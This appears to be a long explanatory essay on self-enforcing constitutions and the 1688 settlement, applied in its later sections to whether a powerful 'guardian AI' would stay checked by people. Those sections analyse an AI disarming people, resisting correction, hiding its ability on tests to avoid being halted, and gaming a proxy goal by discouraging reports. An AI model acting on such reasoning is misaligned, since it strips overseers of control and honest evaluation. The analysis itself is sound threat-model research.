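In Cox's model, a builder invests more as the king becomes more likely to respect his rights. If the return grows with the square root of the sum invested, raising that probability from 0.8 to 1 increases the most profitable investment by 56 percent. The historical figures fit this prediction. In Dan Bogart's data, builders completed about as much work on roads and rivers in the 15 years after 1694 as in the 85 years before 1689.

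But the builders may have gained from Parliament's greater activity rather than from more secure property rights. Parliament now met every year, and the share of proposed laws that passed rose from 30 percent or less between 1660 and 1688 to 59 percent between 1701 and 1715. Bogart and Richardson, in *Adaptable Property Rights*, describe how Parliament became a place where landowners and communities could reorganise old rights to land and resources around 1700. This could make land more useful without making every existing right more secure, since a new road might need to cross the land of someone who did not want it.

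Some important improvements came before 1688. Under a feudal rule called wardship, the king could take temporary control of an estate when its heir was a child, and he often ran it for his own profit. *Institutional Change and Property Rights*, a 2023 article, notes that the settlement of 1660 confirmed the end of this practice.

The best recent evidence comes from the Corporation of London, which governed the City and borrowed from its inhabitants. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the Corporation's account books to calculate the interest it paid from 1638 to 1683. London's interest rates fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century. In 1680, eight years before the Revolution, they briefly reached 4 percent, about the same as in Amsterdam, Europe's leading financial centre. Rates at one London bank rose after the Revolution.

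So Londoners were lending to one another at low interest rates when no one would willingly make the king a long-term loan. They seem to have distrusted the king's promises rather than the safety of property in general. A low interest rate does not prove that they were right to trust the Corporation, which stopped paying interest on its unsecured debts in 1683.

Cox explains the difference by arguing that the Stuarts mainly wanted to escape Parliament's control. When they raised money without Parliament or took away a city's charter, they were usually trying to become absolute rulers, not to seize most people's fields and houses. This argument does not cover the merchants who lost their bullion in 1640, but it may explain why Clark found so little change. Lenders to the government, road builders and others who depended on the Crown's word became safer after 1688, but there is little evidence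 that ordinary property did.

### Did the settlement make England rich?

The claim that the settlement caused economic growth is the weakest of the three. North and Weingast admitted that it is tempting to claim too much, and that no one can be sure what would have happened if the Stuarts had won. They argued that modern economies need secure contracts between strangers, and that England's financial revolution helped it defeat France. They knew of research suggesting that the French economy grew about as fast as the English one in the eighteenth century, but replied that France lost its wars and its colonies and later went bankrupt. Those events are better evidence about France's power than about its prosperity.

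Murrell looked for signs of a wider change in more than fifty series of figures, including wages, prices, patents, taxes and the number of books published. For each series, he tested every year as a possible dividing line and chose the one where the averages before and after it best fitted the figures. He did not find many series changing soon after 1688, as they should have if the Revolution had transformed the country. Change was already widespread before the Revolution and continued after it.

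This is good evidence that English society as a whole did not change direction in 1688, but much weaker evidence about the Crown's credit. His only series on government debt begin in 1691, so they cannot show a change in 1688, and we would not expect a new king to affect the price of bread much.

Clark objects on different grounds in *Institutions*, arguing that medieval England already had secure property, low taxes, stable money and mostly free markets, yet made little or no technological progress for centuries. If so, secure property is not enough to make a country rich, though it might still be necessary, as North and Weingast claimed. Clark adds that government spending averaged 2.2 percent of national income between 1600 and 1688 and soon afterward rose to more than 10 percent, almost all of it for war. The loans that paid for these wars may have drawn money away from private investment.

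Some writers still think that the Revolution made growth possible, but for nearly the opposite reason to North and Weingast's. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* argues that England grew because the Revolution removed vetoes that had held the economy back for centuries. Both accounts can be true, since Parliament could block the king and also override a landowner who objected to a canal. If they are, the settlement helped the economy partly by making some people's rights less secure.

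The Industrial Revolution began more than seventy years after James II fled, and so much happened in between that the settlement's effect on economic growth remains uncertain. The increase in government borrowing, however, was obvious within a decade.

### A king bound, and a Parliament above him

Parliament could bind the Crown because it already had power of its own. Kings had needed its consent for extraordinary taxes since 1297. They also lacked the large standing armies of the French and Spanish kings, and North and Weingast thought that with such an army the Crown would probably have defeated Parliament. William then arrived with a war to fight and a weak claim to the throne, so he needed Parliament's money and support. Parliament's ability to refuse him money mattered more than the new laws.

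Hobbes had predicted that dividing control of money and the army would end in war, but North and Weingast count more than sixty years in which Crown and Parliament stayed in balance. As the Crown weakened later in the eighteenth century, however, so did its check on Parliament. The settlement's framers had worried much more about protecting Parliament from the king than about limiting Parliament's own power.

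Murrell points out that no Act of Parliament ranked above any other. Simple majorities in both houses could therefore repeal any part of the Bill of Rights with the king's assent. Parliament could also suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment. It did so within about a month of the declaration that became the Bill of Rights, and repeatedly over the next century.

In 1716 Parliament passed the Septennial Act, which extended the maximum time between elections from three years to seven, including for its sitting members. Voters had elected those members the year before under the three-year limit, but no court or higher body could hold them to it. The settlement had given lenders good reason to expect repayment because their allies in Parliament could insist on it, but people without such allies had no comparable protection against Parliament.

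## Who enforces a constitution if no one stands above the government?

No court could have punished Parliament for defaulting on the national debt, yet it went on paying its lenders. Several theorists have tried to explain how a government can keep to its own rules without a higher judge. Their main answer is that enforcement can be circular, with the people under a government holding it to the rules and also holding one another to enforcing them.

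### Opinion and numbers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people govern many so easily. In a 1741 essay, he pointed out that force is always on the side of the governed, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true of tyrants too. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

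A guard's obedience may depend on what he expects the other guards to do. Even if he hates the emperor, he will obey if he expects them to arrest him for refusing. All the guards may hate the emperor and still obey for this reason. If each came to expect the others to refuse, the emperor would have no one to enforce his orders.

Hurwicz suggested that guards could watch one another in a circle. This can work only if each guard has a reason of his own to punish the next. If each does his duty only because another guard would punish him otherwise, the circle seems no better than an endless series of higher guards.

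### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can rob either or both. The ruler stays in power unless both groups resist.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned this game into a laboratory experiment. In their version, a group that the ruler robs loses 6, of which he gets 3 and the rest is destroyed. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other group to keep it quiet. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it succeeds.

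| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He robs no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He robs both and neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| He robs A, pays B, and neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| He robs A, pays B, and only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| He robs A, and both resist | Loses power | −1 | −1 |

The ruler would profit most from robbing both groups, but that gives them a common reason to resist. Robbing A and paying B is safer. B gains 1 if it does nothing and loses 1 if it joins a successful resistance, so it does nothing. A can foresee this and doesn't resist either, because fighting alone would only add to its losses. If the three interact only once, the ruler has no reason to respect everyone's rights.

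Now suppose they meet every year. Each group resists any violation, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever fails to resist, both stop resisting, and the ruler robs both every year from then on.

When the ruler robs A and offers B a share, B is 2 better off this year if it accepts, because it gains 1 instead of losing 1. But it will then lose 6 in every later year. With a discount factor of *δ*, that future loss is worth 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, so B resists if

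6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, or *δ* ≥ 1/4.

Even a fairly impatient group will therefore defend its neighbour. The ruler foresees this, so he leaves both groups alone and no one has to fight.

This arrangement needs no higher enforcer because the punishment consists of not resisting. If B fails to help A, A punishes B by refusing to help in return. No one has to make A do this, because once B has stopped resisting, A would lose 1 by resisting alone and achieve nothing.

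The threat does depend on A bearing a grudge, just as a ruler's restraint depends on his subjects not forgiving him too quickly.

The same three parties could also settle into a much worse arrangement, in which the ruler robs A every year, B takes its share, and neither group resists. None of the three can do better by changing only its own behaviour, however patient it is. So the theory explains how a government with no one above it could respect rights, but does not predict that it will. Whether it does depends on what each group expects of the other.

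### A line that everyone can see

The groups also have to agree about what counts as a violation. The ruler in the earlier example promised to raise taxes only for defence, then built what some people called a fortress and others a palace. Group A may be sure that he broke his word without knowing whether Group B agrees.

Suppose the ruler has robbed both groups, and a group that resists suffers additional harm *c*. If A does nothing, it loses 6. If it resists, it loses *c* when B joins in and 6 + *c* when B doesn't. A therefore expects to lose less by resisting only if it thinks the probability that B will join is above *c*/6. When *c* is 1, that probability must be above one in six. If the ruler's soldiers are likely to shoot, so that *c* is 4, it must be above two in three.

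A written constitution can raise that probability. "No taxes without Parliament's consent" is much easier to check than "no taxes except for defence", and each group knows that the other can check it. Schelling called this kind of common reference a focal point, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to.

Weingast applied the game to the Revolution of 1688, and it fits fairly well. The Tories, the Whigs' rivals, had supported Charles II's attack on the Whig towns, but when James II attacked the Tories too, members of both parties turned against him. The Bill of Rights gave them an agreed list of things a king must not do. Murrell found that most of the list was old law, but that hardly matters here, because an old rule becomes more useful once both parties have just publicly declared that they will defend it. Weingast (2005) notes in *The Constitutional Dilemma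 of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of such crises.

Writing the rules down is seldom enough. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, ask why the US Constitution has lasted much longer. They argue that a durable constitution has to lower the stakes of politics as well as provide focal points. Their main example is the Takings Clause, which makes the government pay for private property it takes. A group that loses power under such a rule has less to fear and so less reason to fight. People can also see fairly easily whether the owner got any money. But the clause protects an owner only if other people object when the government doesn't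 pay.

In Weingast's game, each group decides for itself whether the ruler has violated the constitution, which Hobbes thought would lead back to settling disputes by force. It need not do so while the groups agree, because the threat of joint resistance is enough to deter the ruler. But if they sincerely disagree about what the constitution means, the dispute could still lead to violence, as Hobbes feared. A clear text makes such disagreement less likely but cannot rule it out.

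### Ink on paper

Some economists think ordinary laws work the same way. George Mailath, Stephen Morris and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out that a law against theft affects a thief only if a police officer arrests him, a judge sentences him and a jailer locks him up. These officials could have done this before the law existed, and could refuse to do it now. The law works by changing what each of them expects the others to do. Kaushik Basu, who reached a similar view, concluded that any behaviour a law can bring about could also occur without it, if people happened to have the right expectations.

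Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, helps explain this with a story about two peasants who arrive at a ripe field. Each can claim the harvest or defer to the other. Suppose that a peasant who claims it unopposed gets 10, one who defers gets nothing, and if both claim it, they fight and lose 5 each. If they have no way to decide whose field it is, each may claim it two times out of three, and their losses from fighting then equal their gains from the harvests on average.

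Now suppose both peasants recognise a certain woman as chief, and she names one of them. He claims the field because he expects the other to defer, and the other defers because he expects the named peasant to claim it. The chief needs no soldiers for this. She has power over the field only because they both believe she does, which is Hume's point. The peasant she names would pay her up to 10 for the favour, so her position is worth fighting for.

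Neither peasant wants a fight, so words are enough in this case, although Hobbes said that covenants without the sword are only words. Words would not make one peasant repay a loan to the other, because the borrower gains by keeping the money whatever the chief says. Someone must have a reason to punish him if he doesn't repay. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) criticises social scientists who equate law with a stable government that can enforce its rules, and argues that citizens can sustain a legal order by punishing offenders collectively.

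### Thirty captains

Hume's emperor had to keep the loyalty of his guards, and Myerson's main model explains why they might trust him. A leader who wants to take over an island needs captains to fight for him. He can pay them only out of the island's revenue, after he has won. But he then doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep the money.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year. Challengers arrive at random, on average once every five years, and fighting costs each captain 5. Everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The leader and his rival have 30 captains each, so they are equally likely to win.

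A captain pays 5 for an even chance of victory, so he will fight only if victory is worth at least 10 to him. An income that lasts until the next challenge is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.2), or four times the yearly amount. He therefore needs at least 2.5 a year. (Later battles add nothing to this, because the pay only just makes them worth fighting.) The general formula for the lowest pay a captain will accept is

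*c*(*r* + *λ*)/*p*,

where *c* is the cost of fighting, *r* the discount rate, *λ* the yearly rate of challenges and *p* the probability of winning. Thirty captains cost the leader 75 a year, which leaves him 15.

If he keeps paying, he has 15 a year and an even chance of surviving each challenge, which is worth 100 to him in total. If he pays no one, he has 90 a year until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 360, so he cheats. The captains can foresee this, so none of them will fight for him.

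The leader can solve his problem by bringing the captains together in a court, where they will hear about it if he cheats any of them. Suppose that a single complaint would make them all desert him, and that a rival would then depose him at once. Cheating is now worth nothing to him, so he pays them. No one would fight for him without such a court, so giving his supporters the power to overthrow him raises the value of his prospects before the battle from nothing to 50.

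The size of the rival force against which he can recruit anyone depends on what happens when he cheats.

| If the leader cheats a captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit |
|---|---|
| Only that captain deserts, and the others never hear of it | 12 captains |
| All the captains desert, but he rules until the next challenge | 16 captains |
| All the captains desert, and a rival deposes him at once | 38 captains |

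If all rivals can form courts of the last type, each ends up with 30 captains, and a leader without such a court has no chance against them. Myerson therefore expects competition for power to favour leaders whom their own supporters can remove. This pressure comes from challengers, so if they are rare, a leader who cheats can keep the whole revenue for a long time, and a court that can only desert him at the next challenge hardly restrains him.

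Each captain's choice also depends on what he expects the other captains to do. If a rival has 30 captains, no one should join a leader who is expected to have only six, even if he promises them the island's entire revenue, because they would probably lose. A leader needs captains to believe that he will pay them and that enough others believe it too.

Myerson cites the historian Samuel Finer, who observed that the traditional rights of aristocrats and courtiers tightly constrained Louis XIV of France in practice, though he was supposedly an absolute monarch. But few of Louis's subjects were aristocrats.

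### People outside the court

Myerson's court protects the captains who put the leader in power, but they may not care if he cheats someone they consider an outsider. In the grain example, they might welcome the ruler seizing the whole harvest, since it would help pay them.

Outsiders may get some protection indirectly. If a king has sworn for years to obey the constitution and then breaks it, his captains may wonder whether he will break his promises to them next. Myerson suggests that a formal constitution can restrain a ruler in this way. It works only while the captains see the two kinds of promise as connected, and they may not if the victims are people they despise.

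Rights that began as favours to an elite have sometimes spread. English common law began to develop around 1160 because Henry II had to assure equal treatment to people who had fought on opposite sides of a civil war. The Chinese civil service grew in about 980 to share jobs fairly among courtiers of kingdoms that had joined the Song Empire. Later rulers extended both institutions to more people. Myerson also notes that states have often granted political rights because they needed larger armies and could not expect people to fight for a government that owed them nothing.

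A ruling group may refuse to extend rights to others even when doing so would make its government safer, because new members would reduce each existing member's share. A single leader pays a new supporter only enough to make him fight, whereas equal partners must give each new partner a full share. In Myerson's example, a leader facing a rival force of 30 would choose 30 supporters, but equal partners would stop at 22. The smaller group would be more likely to lose, but each partner would have a larger share if it won.

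### Dividing and silencing

In the hopeful version of Weingast's game, the two groups remember who helped them, but the ruler can remember too. Cason and Mui point out that if the ruler robs A and B defends A, he can rob B the next year and offer A the bribe, which A may take. So B may accept the ruler's money even if it hates what he is doing and would gladly pay to stop it.

An experiment tested this on students at two universities, in groups of one leader and two responders. When the groups changed every round and the responders could not communicate, leaders committed a violation 92.5 percent of the time in the later rounds. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds reduced the rate to 67 percent. In shorter games, the rate was between 80 and 88 percent.

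The leaders punished people for helping each other. In nine cases in one set of games, only the bribed responder resisted the leader's first violation, and in eight of them the leader robbed that responder next. When the experimenters hid from the leader which responder was which, bribed responders resisted 30 percent of the time instead of 13 percent.

Violations also fell when responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, though nothing bound them to do as they said. The rate dropped from 92.5 to 75 percent when the groups changed every round, and from 67 to less than 45 percent when the same people stayed together. The bribed responder's message mattered most. If that person did not promise to resist, both resisted in at most 4 percent of cases, but if both promised, they did so in 48 to 70 percent. The rates of violation and resistance were about the same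 in a later experiment by Cason and Mui, in which small groups made each decision instead of individuals.

Students playing for a few dollars do not risk prison, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often people would resist a real ruler. The effect of private messages is more informative, because it suggests why rulers who divide their subjects also try to stop them from talking in private. Cason and Mui mention a Chinese rule that required people to prove their identity with official documents before posting on microblogs. They add that even a club with no political purpose can worry such a ruler, because its members learn whom they can rely on.

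*Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) objects to the Hobbesian picture of isolated individuals, because people everywhere live in local groups that help them get along with their neighbours. Subjects can therefore organize through groups they already have, and a ruler who wants to keep them apart has to break up or control these groups.

Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorised even their closest supporters, and spread so much suspicion that no one dared to organise against them. Myerson replies that a leader whom people expected to behave like this could never have recruited his first supporters, so such tyrannies must be exceptions in which those supporters misjudged him. He adds that the Soviet party elite secured regular privileges for itself after Stalin's death, but by then Stalin had ruled for about a quarter of a century. Myerson's reply gives people a reason to choose their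 leader carefully, but it doesn't help them much if they have already chosen badly.

### Coordinated oppression

The same kind of coordination can keep a cruel rule in place. Basu distinguished dyadic power, in which one person threatens another directly, from triadic power, in which third parties carry out the threat. Suppose a village has a rule against trading with a certain family. A shopkeeper would like to serve the family, but he expects his other customers to shun him if he does, so he refuses. Those customers would shun him because they fear that their neighbours would otherwise shun them. The rule could survive even if everyone in the village privately disliked it.

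In the United States, people outside the agreement suffered far worse. Mittal and Weingast (2013) find in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that, apart from the issue of slavery, the country's constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. White citizens could hold the government to its limits while it upheld slavery. After the Civil War ended slavery, self-enforcing democracy re-emerged, but only for white men.

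One reply is that unequal arrangements are less stable. The chapter *The logic of commitment* argues that the rule of law tends to last longer where the law treats people more equally. Weingast's game suggests why. Group B defends group A because it may need A's help later, but A has little interest in helping B defend laws that give A nothing.

American history supports this reply only in part. Slavery repeatedly threatened to destroy the constitution, as Mittal and Weingast emphasise, and led to a civil war. But Southern states later kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s, and the government did not collapse. Unequal law may be less stable than equal law and still last beyond the lifetimes of many people it harms. The reply also fails if the ruler and B can hold power without A's help, since A's discontent then does them very little harm.

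### Whose guns?

All these theories assume that a ruler's force depends on people who can withhold it. Weingast's ruler falls if both groups resist, and Myerson's leader cannot win without captains. Hampton's ruler, who can be dismissed, needs people willing to serve him. *Guarding the Guardians* starts from the same problem as Hurwicz. It models a society in which the ruling group can share its power, and those who receive some can use it to defend the existing arrangement.

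Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin describe a simple society in which each person has some guns, and any group with enough of them can take over and divide up the wealth. If three commanders have 3, 4 and 5 guns, and the side with more guns always wins, any two could remove the third. But the stronger of the two could then remove his partner, so the weaker one refuses to join the attack. All three survive, although none has promised anything and no one is there to enforce a promise.

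If the strongest commander has 8 guns instead of 5, he can defeat the other two together. He needs no partner, so neither of them can protect himself by refusing to help him. Human rulers are rarely in this position, because other people carry most of their guns, but a guardian AI that controlled its own weapons might be.

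## Would a guardian AI depend on the people it protects?

A guardian AI has to be stronger than anyone who might violate people's rights to be able to stop them. For people to keep a check on it, it also has to be weaker than all of them acting together. A human ruler usually stays within these limits because most of his strength comes from other people. A guardian AI might not need people, and its strength might keep growing.

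### How strong should a guardian be?

Suppose the strongest violator of rights has a strength of 40 and everyone else has a combined strength of 100. A guardian with a strength of 50 could stop the violator, and people could still stop the guardian if slightly more than half of them acted together. But if violators get their own AI, the guardian has to grow stronger to stay ahead of them, and people's strength may not grow as fast.

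| Strongest violator | Guardian, a quarter stronger | Everyone else together | Strengths that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 100 | Between 40 and 100 |
| 80 | 100 | 110 | Between 80 and 110 |
| 160 | 200 | 120 | None |

In the second row, more than nine in ten people would have to join together to stop the guardian. In the last row, any guardian strong enough to do its job is too strong for people to stop. People could still stop such a guardian if their own strength kept pace, perhaps because they had AI of their own, but they would then depend on that AI to obey them.

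A king can also lose strength by misusing it. If he has a strength of 60 and a third of his soldiers desert, he has 40 left, and his opponents gain 20 if the deserters join them. An automated guardian has no soldiers to desert, so it would keep all 60 however many people it outraged.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) examines how an army strong enough to protect a state can also threaten it. It finds that a strong foreign enemy tends to make an army more loyal, because soldiers who overthrew the government would still have to defeat the enemy. A guardian AI with a strong rival might have a similar reason to stay loyal, but this reason would weaken as the AI became stronger than its rival. Paine (2022) points out that an army can also abandon a ruler by declining to put down an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they may have little reason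 to save the ruler. Weapons that follow only the guardian AI's orders would not abandon it in this way.

### Why governments have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because they rely on them for taxes, labour and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

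AI could gradually remove this dependence. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing their output and would lose little revenue by letting its citizens become poor or ignorant. Police officers and soldiers come from the population, so if a government harms its citizens badly enough, its forces may mutiny or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both checks, and automated surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind rivals that automated them.

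The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that does not need its people's taxes may still provide for them, though on its own terms. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, have spent a good deal of their oil money on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is therefore wrong about these two countries when it claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

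Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the dependence that may have helped create them. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a guardian AI might need neither.

### What an AI would pay for

Mohseni modeled this kind of argument as people and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources. If people hold a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *s* measures how productive the resources are for them. Before AI, people held all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.632. If AI makes resources five times as productive for them, they need a share of only 0.2 to do as well as before.

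The AI's independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for people could produce 100 if it had all the resources and people still worked for it. If its independence is 0.7, it would produce 70 alone. If people need 0.2 of the resources to keep working, the AI can give them that share and produce 80 with the rest, so it does better with them. If its independence is 0.9, it would produce 90 alone, so it does better without them.

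In general, such an AI will give people at most a share of 1 minus its independence. This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would compare 900 with 800 instead of 90 with 80 and reach the same decision. Exchange therefore protects people only while the AI needs them enough, which in this example means they have to add more than a fifth of what the AI produces. Comparative advantage, which Thompson relied on, is not enough by itself.

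People may also have leverage because they can do damage. Suppose they could destroy 15 units of output if an AI with an independence of 0.9 cut them off. The AI would be left with 75 units, so it would rather pay them and keep 80. If the AI's output grows tenfold and people can still destroy only 15 units, it keeps 885 by cutting them off but only 800 by paying them. Even when the threat works, the AI would be better off if people could not carry it out, so it has a reason to disarm them.

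An AI that needs people may still give them little. If a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working and refusing would leave them with even less, an AI with all the bargaining power will give them 0.05. Their payoff is then about 0.22, roughly a third of what they had before AI. Mohseni ran his model with more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of these, the AI needed people enough to make a good bargain possible, but people got one without any alignment in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

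It also matters which people the AI needs. If it can buy the same work from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would by refusing. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls something the AI needs, such as computing. These people stay better off than before AI, even if it cares nothing for them, until its independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must be highly aligned even when its independence is only 0.5, mainly because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position. A guardian that depended on a few chip makers might keep its promises to them, as Myerson's leader did to his captains.

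### How much would the guardian have to care?

If the AI no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them, it will leave them what they need only if it cares about them. In Mohseni's model, alignment is the weight *α*, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to people's payoff. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − *α*, to its own goal. Its capability, *κ*, is how much of that goal it can achieve using all the resources.

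Leaving people a share *x* costs the AI *κx* of its goal and gives them *b*, their payoff before AI. It will want to do this only if *αb* is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx*, which means that

*α* > *κx*/(*κx* + *b*).

With *x* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.632, the alignment people need rises quickly with capability.

| Capability (*κ*) | Least alignment that could be enough | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
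|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The middle column holds however the two sides bargain. But a figure such as 0.97 depends on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs, so it does not mean that the AI must be "97 percent good", and the upward trend is more informative than any single number.

The AI may also care about something that only resembles people's welfare. For example, a guardian might learn to reduce reported violations, which it could do partly by discouraging reports. In Mohseni's model, if half of what such an AI cares about is people's actual payoff and the other half is something it cannot change, an alignment of 0.97 works like one of 0.94, which would no longer be enough at a capability of 100.

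The trend towards perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people. Part of the case for this premise is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. That explains why an AI might always want more, but Mohseni only assumes that each unit matters more to the AI as it becomes more capable.

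People may need much less alignment from the AI if the value of its goal doesn't grow with its capability. When Mohseni let that value grow, people needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in about 42 percent of his cases. When he held it fixed, they never needed that much. They still needed some alignment in 63 percent of cases, because an AI with limited wants can still want something that people have.

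### Promises from a party that is growing

An AI that needs people today could promise to treat them well after it stops needing them. But it would have to keep that promise after it had grown stronger. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows how this problem can make two states fight even though both would prefer a deal.

Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war now would destroy a tenth of both, and the winner would take the rest. People have an 80 percent chance of winning now, so they can expect 144 units from fighting. By next year, the AI will have an 80 percent chance of winning. A war then would destroy a tenth of that year's units, so the AI could expect 72 from fighting and would not accept less. The most it can credibly promise people for next year is therefore 28. Even if it gives them all 100 this year, they get only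 128 in total, which is less than the 144 they can expect from war, so they fight now.

Yet both sides would gain from a deal that gave people 75 and the AI 25 every year. People would get 150 instead of 144, and the AI would get 50 instead of the 36 it could expect from war. They cannot reach this deal because the AI would demand better terms next year.

If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, it could credibly promise people 55 next year, and they would have no reason to attack. Powell (2006) derived the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when the rising side's gain in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. A large jump in power is therefore more dangerous than the same gain made in small steps.

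This argument holds even if neither side is hostile or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side may attack even if it does not fear a later attack, to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. His main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but no one could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down, but it probably made them more willing to risk war.

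Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein expects their power to shift quickly, because developers keep training them with more data and computing, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. People would also find it hard to judge how strong these systems were, which could make both sides too confident of winning.

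Goldstein notes that what the two sides bargain over may itself be a source of power. An AI becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited permission shifts power. But Powell's condition suggests that small shifts need not lead to war, so an agreement to proceed in small steps might work if people could verify each step.

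The theory is less useful once an AI is far stronger than people. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side has so little to lose that it has little reason to bargain. A guardian AI would probably have to pass through a period when people could still fight it before it became that strong.

### Stopping in time

People may be able to stop an AI's growth without going to war. In another part of Mohseni's model, people reach a bargain with the present AI and then decide whether to halt the move to a stronger and more independent one. They keep the bargain if they halt, but otherwise they have to bargain again with the AI in a stronger position. People halt if they expect the new bargain to be worse for them, even if both sides could have gained from the more capable AI.

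Mohseni worked through an example with many possible versions of the later AI. If the AI cared nothing for people, they halted it at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of cases. Raising its alignment to 0.8 increased this figure to 86 percent, because a more caring AI gives people a better bargain now, so they have more to lose when it becomes stronger. At an alignment of 0.99 the figure was still 43 percent, and it reached zero only slightly above 0.995. If the AI could commit in advance to a later share, people would halt it only when no later bargain was preferred by both sides.

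People who halted a guardian would also lose some of its protection. If the strongest violators kept growing in the meantime, people might have to choose between a guardian they could not check and no effective guardian. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities to prevent sudden shifts in power. If a guardian were limited this way, the violators would have to be limited too, and someone would have to be strong enough to enforce the limit on them.

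People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any highly capable AI, such an AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it and that testers catch 70 percent of attempts to hide ability. Hiding then brings it 30 on average, so it gains by hiding if it loses less than 30 by doing so. Mohseni finds that even an aligned AI would hide its ability under these conditions if it valued continuing, so hiding would not prove that it was hostile. He concludes that people should not base the decision to halt on capability alone.

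Mohseni gives two reasons for making commitments early. The terms of a commitment have to be bargained over, and people will get better terms while they can still halt the AI. A later AI may also be able to outthink whoever is supposed to enforce its commitments. *Position* likewise recommends that governments tax AI use early, before they lose all reason to care about citizens.

However, a promise made early can still be broken later. A government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax, just as the French government took the vote away from millions of men two years after they had won it. An early agreement is most useful if it changes what the AI will later be able to do. Fearon points out that a rising state may limit its own strength, or hand some of it to a rival, to avoid a preventive attack. For example, people could ask a guardian to let them keep control of its power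 stations, but this would work only until the guardian could build its own.

### A guardian with modest wants

The case against relying on the guardian's needs is weaker if the guardian wants little. Mohseni accepts that an AI has no reason to make people worse off if it can get what it wants without taking anything from them. People would then keep what they had before AI, even if the AI would not bargain with them.

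A guardian could hardly leave people alone, though, because its job is to intervene in their lives. Its aims might also be open-ended. An AI that wanted to prevent every rights violation could always find a use for another camera or drone. If it put enough value on each small gain in security, its decent-sounding goal could be as hard to satisfy as a goal of making paperclips.

Modest wants also don't give people any say over the guardian. Mohseni extends his model to people who value being able to correct the AI as well as having goods to consume. Let *ρ* be the probability that they would use full control to correct it, *c* the weight they put on control, and *g* the value, at most 1, of what the AI is achieving. An AI with all the bargaining power will accept correction only if its alignment is at least

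*ρg*/(*ρg* + *c*).

If *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, this is about 0.17 when the probability of correction is 0.1 and 0.64 when it is 0.9. The figure rises as correction becomes more likely, because the AI then has more to lose by allowing it, but it does not rise with the AI's capability.

### Could people become very cheap to keep?

In a richer economy, protecting people might take only a negligible share of resources. When people required a fifth of all resources, a guardian with a capability of 100 needed an alignment of at least 0.97 to protect them. If technology made resources 500 times as productive in people's hands instead of five times, they would need a share of only 0.002, and the minimum alignment would fall back to 0.24.

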